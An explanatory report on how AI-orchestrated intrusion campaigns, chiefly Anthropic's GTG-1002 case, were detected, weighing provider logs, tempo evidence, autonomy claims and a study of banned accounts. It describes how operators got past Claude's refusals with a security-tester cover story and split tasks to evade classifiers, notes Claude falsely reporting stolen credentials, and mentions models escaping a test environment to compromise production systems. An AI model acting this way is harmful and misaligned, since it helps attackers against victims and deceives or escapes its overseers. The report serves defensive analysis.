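# How defenders detected real AI-orchestrated intrusion campaigns

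## What an AI-orchestrated intrusion is and who can see it

An AI-orchestrated intrusion is a break-in to a computer network in which an AI model chooses and carries out most of the technical steps, while people set the targets and approve a few decisions. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave an early public account in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Since 2024, other AI developers, cloud and security companies, and some victims have published accounts of intrusions in which a model did part or most of the work.

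An account of how an operation came to light depends a good deal on who wrote it, because the writers did not all observe the same things. The company that runs the model (the provider) can read the requests that reach it but has no sensors inside the attacked network. Those sensors belong to the attacked organisation, which never sees the prompts.

### The stages of an intrusion

Intruders go through roughly the same stages with or without AI. ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. Five of those tactics are enough to follow most cases. Suppose a freight company has a website where customers track parcels, an office network behind it, and a database of customer records.

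The intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's machines face the internet and what software they run. The tracking site uses an outdated program with a known flaw, and the intruder gains first access by using that flaw to run commands on the web server. The account that runs the website has few rights, so the intruder looks for a way to gain more, which is privilege escalation, and finds an administrator's password in a settings file. With that password the intruder logs in to one machine after another (lateral movement) until reaching one that can connect to the database. The intruder then copies the customer records to a server outside the company, a data theft step that MITRE lists as exfiltration.

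The remaining tactics include keeping a way back in, stealing passwords and avoiding detection. The order of the tactics is not fixed, since an intruder who reaches a new machine usually has to start looking around again.

### What the model and its scaffold do

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a sequence of tasks. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model outputs a request to run one of them with particular settings. The scaffold runs the tool and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, the scaffold also saves notes to files so that a later session can continue the work. Larger scaffolds split the work among several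 instances of the model, with one assigning tasks to the others.

Many scaffolds connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside software. Its specification distinguishes hosts (the AI applications), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers (services that offer data or tools). A server can offer a company calendar or a network scanner, and the model needs only a description of the tool and the settings it accepts. Ordinary businesses use MCP every day, so MCP traffic alone is not a sign of an attack.

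To attack the freight company, the operator types in the company's name. The model runs the scanner, reads the results and picks the tracking site as the weakest point. It writes code to exploit the flaw there and, when the code fails, uses the error message to revise it. Once on the web server, it searches the settings files for passwords, tests which passwords work on which machines, and records the results. When it reaches the database, it uses the table names to identify which tables hold customer records, copies those tables, and writes a summary. The operator steps in twice, first to approve the use of the exploit and later to approve what to take.

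### From advice to orchestration

AI can be involved in an intrusion to different degrees. At the low end, the model explains how a flaw works or writes a script, and a person does everything on the network by hand. Further along, the model has tools and executes commands, but a person reads each result and decides which command to run next. At the high end, called orchestration, the model both chooses the steps and executes them. The degree of involvement can change within a single operation, for instance if the model orchestrates the reconnaissance and a person takes over once inside the network.

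Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, offers a finer scale, adapted from the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its six levels run from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5 (full autonomy, which he calls aspirational). At Level 2, the AI helps to plan and a human executes. At Level 3, the AI can scan and exploit by itself in well-defined situations, while a human handles the edge cases. At Level 4, it handles nearly the whole job under some oversight. He wrote the scale for security testing, so it also counts whether the system can repair the vulnerabilities it finds, an ability that intruders don't need.

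In Mayoral-Vilches's view, a system that must wait for a person's approval is at Level 3 at most, however long it runs between approvals. By that standard, the freight company's intruder used a Level 3 system, even though the model did nearly all of the work. Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the 2025 campaign is compatible with this standard, because the estimate concerns AI's share of the work and the standard concerns who holds a veto. The word "autonomous" alone doesn't make clear whether it refers to AI's share of the work or the lack of a human veto.

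The same ambiguity explains an apparent conflict in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. The report cites the 80 to 90 percent figure but also states that there were no reports of general-purpose AI conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. "End-to-end" means that humans play no part in the attack. The report also came out five months before two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) summarises that incident.

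### Who sees what

The provider has the most direct view of the AI. Its records can include the operator's instructions, the model's replies, the tool output that the scaffold sent back, the account details and the timing of every request. Providers run this traffic through classifiers, which are automated filters that score requests or conversations for signs of misuse. A classifier can flag an account for human investigators or block a request immediately.

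But the provider sees only part of an intrusion. Its records cover only its own models, as Anthropic acknowledged of its 2025 investigation, and an attacker who runs a freely downloadable model on private hardware leaves no provider records. An attacker can also split an operation into small tasks that each look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who use stolen API keys, the password-like strings that give software access to a model, so the activity appears to belong to the key's owner. The provider also knows what happened on the target only from what the scaffold sends back, so model output reporting a working password may be false.

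The target side means the attacked organisation and whoever watches its networks. It has records of connections, logins, running programs and file transfers, to the extent that someone switched the logging on. For the freight company, the two sets of records might look like this:

| Stage | In the provider's records | In the freight company's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | An instruction naming the company; the scanner's output | A burst of connections from an unfamiliar address, among many unrelated scans |
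| First access | Drafts of exploit code, with the error messages between them | Malformed requests to the tracking site, then a new program running on the web server |
| Privilege escalation | The text of a settings file and the model's remark that it holds a password | An administrator login from the web server |
| Lateral movement | A list of machines and the password that opens each | Logins to several machines within minutes |
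| Data theft | A summary of the customer tables; the operator's approval | A large transfer to an outside address |

Nothing in the right-hand column mentions AI. A person or a conventional script could have produced every line. MITRE's catalogue entry for the 2025 campaign lists scanning of address ranges, creation of a local account and logins with harvested passwords, all of which human intruders have used for decades. A defender can recognise each technique and still not know who or what chose it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe this as a fault in ATT&CK, which had no entries for a model chaining stages together or deciding by itself where to go next.

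Analysts who obtain the attacker's code, either from an infected machine or from a server the attacker left open, have a third view of an intrusion. The code can contain direct evidence of AI, such as written instructions to a model or the address of a model service, or only hints, such as unusually tidy comments. It rarely shows how it was used. A person often runs a model-written script from start to finish, so AI-written code is weak evidence that AI ran the operation. Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 560 had used its models to develop malware, while only 54 had used them for lateral movement.

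Outsiders can also see part of an intrusion, such as a researcher who comes across a server full of stolen files, a bank that sees card numbers for sale, or another company that the same intruder attacked. An outsider usually has only one piece of evidence and doesn't know how it got there. That piece can still matter more than anything in the logs if nobody has looked at the logs yet. Outsiders and investigators often share indicators of compromise, which are traces such as a network address or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) that others can use to search their own systems for the same intruder.

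Organisations have to cooperate to combine their views of an intrusion, and they sometimes do. Microsoft published one espionage group's method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026, and Anthropic later described the AI workflows behind that group's operations.

### Four questions to ask of a case

It helps to sort the evidence into four kinds. The detection trigger is the observation that first made a defender look. Evidence of AI use shows that a model wrote the code or issued the commands. Evidence of autonomy shows that the model acted without a person directing each step. The fourth kind covers things that only hindered the attacker, which can be mistaken for one of the other three.

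Suppose the freight company noticed nothing. Two weeks after the theft, a security researcher finds an unprotected server with the company's customer records on it and sends an email, which is the detection trigger. The company's investigators obtain a copy of the server's contents and find, next to the stolen records, a file of instructions addressed to a language model, with an account number for the service that runs it. The file is evidence of AI use, but it doesn't show who directed the work, since a person could have used the same file and approved every command. The investigators send the account number to the provider, which finds evidence of autonomy in nine hours of tool requests, each shaped by the output before it, with only three short messages from a human (the company's name and two approvals).

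The provider also finds that, midway through the operation, the model reported a second administrator password that did not exist, a fabrication also called a hallucination. The model spent two hours trying this password across the network. The company logged the failed logins, but no alert rule flagged them. The hallucination therefore slowed the attacker down but did not help expose the operation.

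With one more alert rule, the failed logins would have been the trigger. Whether a signal counts as a trigger depends on what happened in that case, especially the order of events. Being visible to someone who looked afterwards is not enough. According to Anthropic's announcement of the 2025 campaign, for example, the company first detected suspicious activity and later established what it was. The full report treats the request rate as evidence of autonomy and the model's false claims as an obstacle for the attacker.

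Evidence of autonomy needs the most care. A high tempo, the rate and regularity of actions over time, can rule out a person at the keyboard, because no human can type several commands a second, but it can't rule out an ordinary script. Mayoral-Vilches distinguishes automation, which executes steps that somebody defined in advance, from autonomy, which adapts to situations that nobody programmed for. To rule out a script, an investigator has to find choices that depended on what the intruder had just learned. The traffic between model and scaffold is the clearest record of those choices.

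### Why laboratories need the field cases

Laboratories that test the hacking abilities of AI models mostly use execution grading, which passes or fails an attack by whether it worked when run. The usual setting is a cyber range, a simulated network built for such tests. Stealth grading scores an attack by how likely defenders were to notice it, and how soon. Execution grading doesn't measure detection, so the freight company's intruder would pass whether the alarm went off in the first minute or never. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two models broke into a hardened range in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out that the range had no security operations centre (a team that watches the network) and no incident response.

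Dawson and Wood divide the ordinary success rate into the share of valid runs in which an agent completes the task cleanly and the share in which it completes the task but gives itself away. Three language models act as judges, reading everything the agent did and looking for lapses in discretion. A real defender has much less evidence, has other work to do, and may have turned off the relevant log, so a lapse that is obvious in a full transcript might go unnoticed for months on a live network.

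The field cases can supply some of what such a test lacks, namely which signals led someone to investigate. But they have a serious limitation as data: every published case is one that somebody eventually noticed, so they can't show how many intruders went undetected.

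## The September 2025 espionage campaign as the provider saw it

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic has high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. GTG-1002 had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of intrusions. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* gives the number as four.

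Nearly everything public about the case comes from Anthropic, which published an announcement and a longer report in November 2025. A month later, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath to Congress. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The three accounts agree in outline, but the testimony fills some gaps in the report, and the accounts word a few important claims differently.

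### How the operation ran

The operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can write code and run commands. A person entered a target. The framework then ran separate instances of Claude on several targets at once, giving each a narrow job, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own. According to Graham, the group also spread the jobs over many accounts and hid its location behind a network of relays it controlled.

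Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. The claim was plausible because hired testers and intruders use many of the same tools, and GTG-1002 relied almost entirely on open-source ones.

Anthropic's full report includes an example of a break-in. Claude scanned the target's systems and found a flaw that let outsiders make the company's server send requests on their behalf. It wrote code to exploit the flaw, checked that it worked, and wrote a report for the operator. Once the operator approved, Claude used the exploit to get in and began to list the services on the internal network.

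Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tested which systems each one opened. At one technology company it searched databases, extracted data and sorted the results by their value as intelligence. The operators themselves decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. Claude saved its progress in structured files so work could resume after a break of hours or days. Anthropic also found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

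After the first alert, Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse much of the data.

### What raised the alarm

Anthropic devoted half a sentence of its report to what triggered detection. After describing how the operators posed as security testers, it wrote that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". It didn't explain "sustained", which could mean long sessions, a high volume of requests, or the same kinds of task repeated day after day.

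Graham testified that Anthropic runs several automated systems that look for suspicious activity, including classifiers and YARA rules, which are search patterns that analysts write to match known malicious text or code. One of these systems raised an alert, which prompted an immediate human investigation. When a congressman asked whether a person or software had found the attack, Graham said it was both, with the software first.

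Graham also said that tasks which seem harmless separately can form a malicious pattern together. He was explaining how the group had avoided detection, and he never said that the alert came from a system that combines tasks. A single careless request could have triggered a rule and led investigators to the rest, although the word "sustained" makes this less likely.

Anthropic did not have to search for evidence of AI use, because its records were of people using Claude. It was harder to establish what happened on the targets' networks. Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions but does not say how, and the method matters because Claude sometimes reported successes that had not occurred.

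In these false reports, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. Anthropic does not describe detecting the group through such mistakes, or a victim noticing the useless logins. In its account, the fabricated findings hindered the operators, who had to check every result before relying on it. Anthropic wrote that this limitation "emerged during investigation", and the investigation began only after the alert, which also suggests that the false reports did not expose the group. Anthropic does not say whether invented credentials ever appeared in a victim's logs.

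### Tempo and the input-output gap

Anthropic bases its claim of autonomy partly on the rate of requests. At the campaign's peak, Claude received thousands, often several per second, which Anthropic treats as proof that the model was working on its own rather than answering a person's questions.

The first version of the announcement gave the rate as "thousands of requests per second", which was roughly a thousand times too high. Anthropic corrected it the next day, 14 November, but a commentary from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, repeated the old figure after the December hearing.

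The corrected figure is still too fast for a person typing. It is less useful for judging how long the activity lasted, because 3,000 requests at three per second would take only about 17 minutes. Anthropic called the rate sustained, but it published no chart of requests over time and didn't say how much of the campaign ran near the peak rate.

It is also unclear whether the rate describes one account or all of them together. Suppose 30 instances of Claude ran at once and sent three requests per second between them. Each would send one request every ten seconds. No single operator could keep up with that, but a team with one person per instance might manage it for a short while. Nobody has suggested that GTG-1002 worked this way, and it would have been a strange use of a tool built to run by itself. Still, how well the report's phrase "physically impossible request rates" holds up depends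 on whether the rate is for one account or all of them.

A high request rate is also normal for Claude Code, where one typed instruction can set off dozens of requests. The rate can therefore distinguish an agent from a chat, but not a malicious agent from a legitimate one. This may be why Anthropic cites it as evidence of autonomy and never says that it led to the detection.

Anthropic's other quantitative argument is that the data Claude read far exceeded the text it wrote. Anthropic concluded from this gap that Claude was analysing the data itself instead of explaining things to a human reader. A chatbot's answer to a person is often longer than the question, such as five paragraphs about a two-line error message, whereas an agent sorting stolen data might read thousands of database rows and write a single command.

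The inference is reasonable but weaker than the one from tempo. A person who uploads a long contract and asks for a one-paragraph summary creates the same gap between input and output while directing every step. Claude also wrote a good deal for human readers, including the reports that operators reviewed before each approval. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the gap or compare it with ordinary use of Claude Code, where the model may read a whole program to change one line.

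Both measures are also consistent with an ordinary program making the decisions and calling on Claude for each piece of work. The report gives some support to this reading. Anthropic describes Claude in one passage as the orchestration system that broke the attack into tasks, but in the next paragraph as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system, whose logic tracked the attack and moved it from phase to phase. People presumably designed that logic, so they may have made some of the choices that look like Claude's in advance.

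The content of the work is the better evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude determined which credentials opened which services, and that the framework adapted later requests to the results of earlier ones. A fixed script can't do much of this on an unfamiliar network. However, Anthropic only describes these choices and released no traffic excerpt that would let an outsider follow one.

Graham also said that the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for national holidays, which Anthropic used as part of its evidence that the group was affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party. These breaks could help show how autonomously Claude worked. If its requests continued while the human messages stopped for lunch, it was plainly working unattended, but if both stopped, it depended on its operators more than the headline figure suggests. Graham described only the operators'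 behaviour, so either is possible.

### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Sources differ on what the headline figure of 80 to 90 percent measures. According to the full report, Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, and people contributed 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". According to the announcement, Claude performed 80 to 90 percent of the campaign. Graham applied the figure to the campaign's tasks in his written testimony and to work that previously required humans in his opening remarks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out the mismatch between the report and the announcement and said it was unclear whether Anthropic meant two different things.

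Two tables in the report allow a rough check. They list Claude's working time and the operator's, one for finding and exploiting a vulnerability and the other for extracting data from a database. The human share is the operator's time divided by the total. For exploitation, it could be as low as 2 minutes out of 242, with 2 minutes of human work and 4 hours of Claude's, or as high as 10 minutes out of 70, with 10 minutes of human work and 1 hour of Claude's.

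| | Exploitation example | Data extraction example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1–4 hours | 2–6 hours |
| Operator's time | 2–10 minutes | 5–20 minutes |
| Operator's share of time, full range | 0.8–14% | 1.4–14% |
| Operator's share if short jobs need short reviews and long jobs need long ones | 3–4% | 4–5% |
| Operator's share of the listed steps | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

Measured by time, the human share is mostly below the claimed 10 to 20 percent. For exploitation, it passes 10 percent only if the operator took about seven minutes or more and Claude finished within an hour and a half. In the last row, which counts each line in the tables as one step regardless of how long it took, the human share is within the claimed range both times. Anthropic hasn't explained how it calculated the figure, so the match may be a coincidence, but it fits Graham's description of the figure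 as a share of tasks.

Time and effort would differ even with perfect records. An hour of Claude scanning a network isn't comparable to an hour of a person's attention, and the two minutes a person spends deciding whether to attack a government agency may matter more than everything Claude did that morning. The tables also leave out the earlier work people did to choose the targets, build the framework and find a cover story Claude would accept. The claim about tactical work can still hold without that preparation, but the announcement's claim about the whole campaign is harder to defend, because preparation is ordinarily considered part of a campaign.

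Anthropic labels both tables as examples, so they aren't averages for the campaign. They may also make the operation look more efficient than it usually was, because two to ten minutes is little time to check several hours of work. Graham testified that the false reports forced operators to spend more time validating results, and the report calls for "careful validation" of everything Claude claimed.

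Two other figures are even rougher. Graham gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. That would make Claude's share of the work ten out of eleven, or 91 percent, which is close to the top of the claimed range but depends on a guess about how many people the job would have needed. The announcement gives a figure of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". If a campaign means the attack on one target, 30 targets would involve at most 120 to 180 decisions, and probably far fewer, since most of the attacks failed and some must have ended before the later approvals.

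These numbers are consistent once their units are clear. The figure is best read as a rough share of hands-on steps. It doesn't measure how well Claude would have done without a person to approve its next move.

### The sceptics' case

Outside researchers objected within days. Some doubted that the events could have happened as described, others doubted that they mattered much, and many complained that they had no way to check.

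Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the claimed capability. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why the models give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when everyone else gets "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". His question misreads the figure, which is the share of the work Claude did, not how often it complied or succeeded. Anthropic's account also answers part of the question. The attackers used a cover story to get around Claude's refusals, and they too received fabricated findings.

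Tentler's more general point, that attackers seldom get abilities out of a model that nobody else can, was a fair reason for caution in November 2025, but it is much weaker now that two models have broken into AISI's hardened cyber range. Those were later models, so their success can't confirm what Claude did a year before. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave CyberScoop a more relevant comparison. In March 2025, the company saw attackers copying and pasting from chats to build malware or phishing lures. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. Klein called the September operation the most autonomous misuse the company had seen. This progression is believable, but it again relies on Anthropic's own observations.

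The doubts about the campaign's importance are easier to accept. Ars Technica noted that only a small number of attacks succeeded and asked whether a more traditional approach, with more human involvement, would have done better. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence similarly said in the PC Gamer article that the tools speed things up for a tiny fraction of attackers and lower their labour costs. Graham conceded in his testimony that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. An AI could still have done most of the work in a campaign that used familiar tools and had a low success rate.

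Defenders can generally detect the kinds of tools used in the operation, as Ars Technica remarked, but Anthropic's accounts mention no target that noticed the intruder before Anthropic did. In those accounts, Anthropic warned the victims. Some targets may have blocked the attack without learning what it was, which would help explain the failures, but no public evidence shows whether this happened.

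Anthropic has answered the complaint about evidence least well. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports Beaumont's criticism that the company published no indicators of compromise. The security blog mbgsec (2025) added that there were no code snippets or network captures either, and Tentler wanted to see logs. Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements. Without published indicators, companies that aren't partners can't search their own networks for GTG-1002, and independent researchers can't test Anthropic's account.

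Publishing the indicators of compromise would have settled less than critics seem to assume. A list of addresses could help confirm that somebody attacked these organisations, but it would not show whether Claude or a person chose each step. Hashes of open-source tools would match tools that many security testers use. The evidence of autonomy is in the exchanges between Claude and the framework. These contain victims' data and a working method of attack, so Anthropic has good reasons not to publish them in full. It could have published a redacted excerpt or let an outside expert examine the records and report on them, but it has announced neither.

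mbgsec also asked why Chinese attackers would use an American company's product at all, when they have Chinese models to choose from and every reason to keep their methods secret. Graham's answer was that the group probably wanted Claude's coding and agentic abilities, which were better than the alternatives. He went on to use the case as an argument for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic supports. The answer may well be right. It also shows how much the company had riding on the story.

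Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the whole thing a "marketing stunt". Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since a report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers also advertises Claude, and the company closed its report by recommending AI for defence. But it also admitted that spies had used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed, that most of the attacks failed and that Claude made things up, which a pure advertisement would probably have left out. Graham also repeated the main claims under oath, which makes inventing them riskier but adds no independent evidence.

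The campaign's entry in the MITRE catalogue, one of two later publications that can look like confirmation, reads like a careful classification of a published text. Every technique in it cites the same reference, and the wording closely follows Anthropic's report. MITRE lists the group's testing servers under compromised infrastructure, although Anthropic never wrote that the group had hijacked them. There is no sign that MITRE examined any of the victims' systems.

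The other publication is Anthropic's own 2026 study of banned accounts. In it, Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, even though it used no more techniques than many medium-risk attackers. They also added some details, including that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and that the compromised targets included critical infrastructure. Anthropic designed the scoring scale and applied it to its own records. The score shows that the company still stood by its account seven months later, and how unusual it considers the case among those it has seen.

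It is very likely that the campaign took place and that Claude did a large part of the technical work. The degree of Claude's autonomy is less certain. Anthropic is the only party known to have seen the relevant records, and its published arguments fit anything from a nearly independent agent to a closely supervised one inside a well-designed program.

### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic has never said which filter detected the campaign. Graham named classifiers and YARA rules as examples of what the company runs. A YARA rule matches something specific that an analyst has seen before, so a match would suggest that GTG-1002 reused a known tool or phrase. A classifier could have reacted to the general character of the requests. Companies keep such details private so that attackers can't adjust to them, but this means outsiders can't tell whether the method that caught this campaign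 would work again.

How long the campaign ran before detection is only partly known. The November publications gave no figure, but Graham testified in December that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Asked why detection took that long, he cited the hidden network, the split tasks and the cover story. That period excludes any earlier work that Anthropic couldn't tie to an attack, such as building and testing the framework. The end date is also unclear, because Anthropic banned accounts over the ten days after detection. Some accounts could have stayed active for more than three weeks in total.

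Anthropic also hasn't said how many accounts the group used, how much data it took or how often Claude fabricated a result. The fabrication rate would be especially useful for judging whether false findings could serve as an alarm in future.

The number of false alarms is also missing. Claude has millions of users, including security professionals who spend days scanning networks and testing passwords with their clients' permission. A filter that reacts to sustained security work will flag many of them. The filter is very good if the alert for GTG-1002 was one of ten that week, but if it was one of ten thousand, the credit belongs mostly to whoever decided to open that alert. In that case, the group might have continued for another month if the week had been slightly busier.

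## What providers' records show across many cases

An automated alert led Anthropic to GTG-1002. Other disclosures describe different starting points, and some don't say how the investigation began. Often someone already had a reason to look at an account, and then used the provider's records to find out what it had done.

### Starting from groups already known

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five state-linked hacking groups, from Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, had been using OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company was tracking more than 300 groups and began the search outside the model service, on infrastructure it knew the groups used. It shared the activity it collected there with OpenAI, which closed the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*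 also credits the exchange of information with Microsoft. Microsoft does not explain which traces connected the infrastructure to particular accounts.

In this account, the groups' prompts did not reveal them, and many would have looked harmless. Forest Blizzard, a group that Microsoft links to Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication and radar imaging and asked for help with basic scripts. An engineering student might ask the same things. A filter that judges content finds little evidence in such requests, but matching a connection to a known group's infrastructure works however innocent the request is. Matching fails if the group is new or connects from infrastructure nobody has seen before.

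Providers found the evidence of AI use in the accounts. People asked the models questions and used the answers, so there was no autonomous activity to prove. Microsoft found no significant attack that relied on the models it was monitoring.

Google (2025) took a similar approach the following January. Its Threat Intelligence Group examined how government-backed groups it already tracked were using Gemini, Google's model. Analysts used a language model to help review the activity. The study provides a good deal of information about the habits of these groups, but very little about anyone Google wasn't tracking.

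Prompts sometimes revealed details of attackers' systems outside the provider's platform. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* covers a later Google report, from November 2025, in which one group's request to Gemini exposed its keys and the domains it used to control its malware. The mistake helped Google disrupt the campaign. Google may already have been watching the group, so the case is better evidence that prompts can help an investigation than that they can start one.

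### Hunts, bulk analysis and automatic bans

Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* describes an unusually wide range of detection triggers. Its main case is GTG-2002, a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort victims. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

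In its chapter on GTG-2002, Anthropic doesn't say how it found the case. In a different chapter, on a Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure, Anthropic writes that it identified the group "through ad hoc threat hunting", as it had with "the first case". The first case in the report is GTG-2002, so Anthropic presumably found both through threat hunting.

Threat hunting means analysts search the records for intruders without waiting for an alert. If the hunting was ad hoc, no routine check had flagged these accounts. After GTG-2002, Anthropic began to develop a classifier for this type of activity, along with another detection method to make sure its standard enforcement systems would capture similar behaviour. Those systems had apparently missed GTG-2002. The campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months, which also suggests that no automated system stopped it early.

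The new classifier may have raised the alert for GTG-1002, which came only weeks after this report.

Anthropic bases its account of GTG-2002's autonomy on the decisions Claude made, such as how to enter a network, which data to take and how much ransom to demand. The report also includes a session summary, labeled as simulated, in which the criminal had switched off confirmations. That would have let Claude run commands without asking, but because the summary is simulated, it is not good evidence of autonomy. The group in Vietnam used Claude for 12 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, more than many autonomous operations need, but Claude served only as an adviser and programmer.

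The investigations in the report's shorter cases began in other ways. Public reporting exposed North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, and private intelligence sharing then led Anthropic to more accounts. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio, its automated tool for analysing usage while preserving privacy. It could connect its own records to outside evidence in that case, because samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning site, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

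In another case, a North Korean group created four accounts on a single day in October 2024. Automated checks banned two of them, and the group abandoned the others. It had sent no prompts, so the checks must have reacted to something else. Anthropic notes that the group used addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published. Because detection came before the group used Claude, there is no evidence of AI use, and we can only guess from the group's earlier campaigns what it wanted from Claude.

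### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show which of these triggers is typical. The 2026 study by Guru and colleagues covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They write that automated safeguards and the company's investigators found the accounts, but they don't say how many each found, so we can't tell whether the alert in the GTG-1002 case was typical.

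Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, choosing those with enough detail to match against ATT&CK. They summarised what each account had done and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

This selection method probably skews the sample towards longer and busier misuse, because an account that a filter shut down after two requests leaves little to match. The sample also includes only people Anthropic caught. If attackers who make few requests are harder to catch, the typical account in the study is more active than the typical attacker.

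Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. Risk formulas traditionally multiply their components, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. Suppose an account rates 0.9 for threat, 0.8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, because nobody has found a victim yet. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 1.7 out of a possible 3. Adding therefore keeps an account with working malware and no known victim on the investigators' list, but the resulting score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

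The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the period to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute this mainly to attackers asking for more help inside live networks, but they concede better detection may explain some of it. Outsiders can't separate the two effects because Anthropic's filters changed during the same year.

Several things that investigators usually look at turned out to say little about risk:

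| Attribute | Finding |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques | Median of 16 per account; correlation with risk 0.27 |
| Technical skill | Correlation with risk 0.28, after removing skill from the score |
| Way of using Claude | 80 percent misused Claude Code; risk was about the same for chat, API and coding tools |

A correlation of 1 would mean risk rose in exact proportion to the attribute, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in risk that the attribute accounts for, which is about 7 percent for the number of techniques and 8 percent for skill. A defender who used either attribute to rank accounts by risk would not do much better than chance.

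GTG-1002, which got the maximum score, used only 30 techniques. That is nearly twice the median, but several low-risk accounts used more.

Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement predicted risk far better than any other technique. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between machines had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

That finding is partly circular. Anthropic's scoring gives lateral movement and a few other activities inside a network the highest risk weight per actor, so accounts that use them should score higher almost by design. The study removed skill from the score before testing how well skill predicted risk, but it describes no such adjustment for lateral movement. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, but lateral movement is still a sensible marker, since someone who asks Claude to log in to one machine after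 another is probably inside somebody else's network.

It would also miss many intruders, because they can do that part by hand and leave the rest to the model. To the provider, they would then look like programmers interested in malware.

### What a count of techniques leaves out

Two accounts can look identical in a table of techniques even if their owners used Claude very differently. For example, one person might ask Claude about 16 techniques in separate questions over three months, trying some of the answers and giving up on others. Another might type a single instruction and have Claude work through the same 16 techniques in an afternoon, choosing each one based on the result of the last.

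The count leaves out the order of the steps, the time between them, who chose the next step, and whether anyone ran the code. These facts distinguish orchestration from advice, and a provider's records contain most of them before an analyst reduces the records to a list.

Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for what the list misses, including autonomous execution over many steps, the model's decisions about where to go next, and the use of outside tools through MCP servers and similar interfaces. The company is also extending its classifiers and probes (usually small detectors that read a model's internal activity) to cover the techniques most common among high-risk accounts.

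All three signals also appear in the work of hired security testers. Anthropic responds by blocking some requests outright, such as those for ransomware, and sending work that could be either attack or defence through a programme that verifies defenders. As of June, it had published no figures on how many attackers or how many testers the new signals flag.

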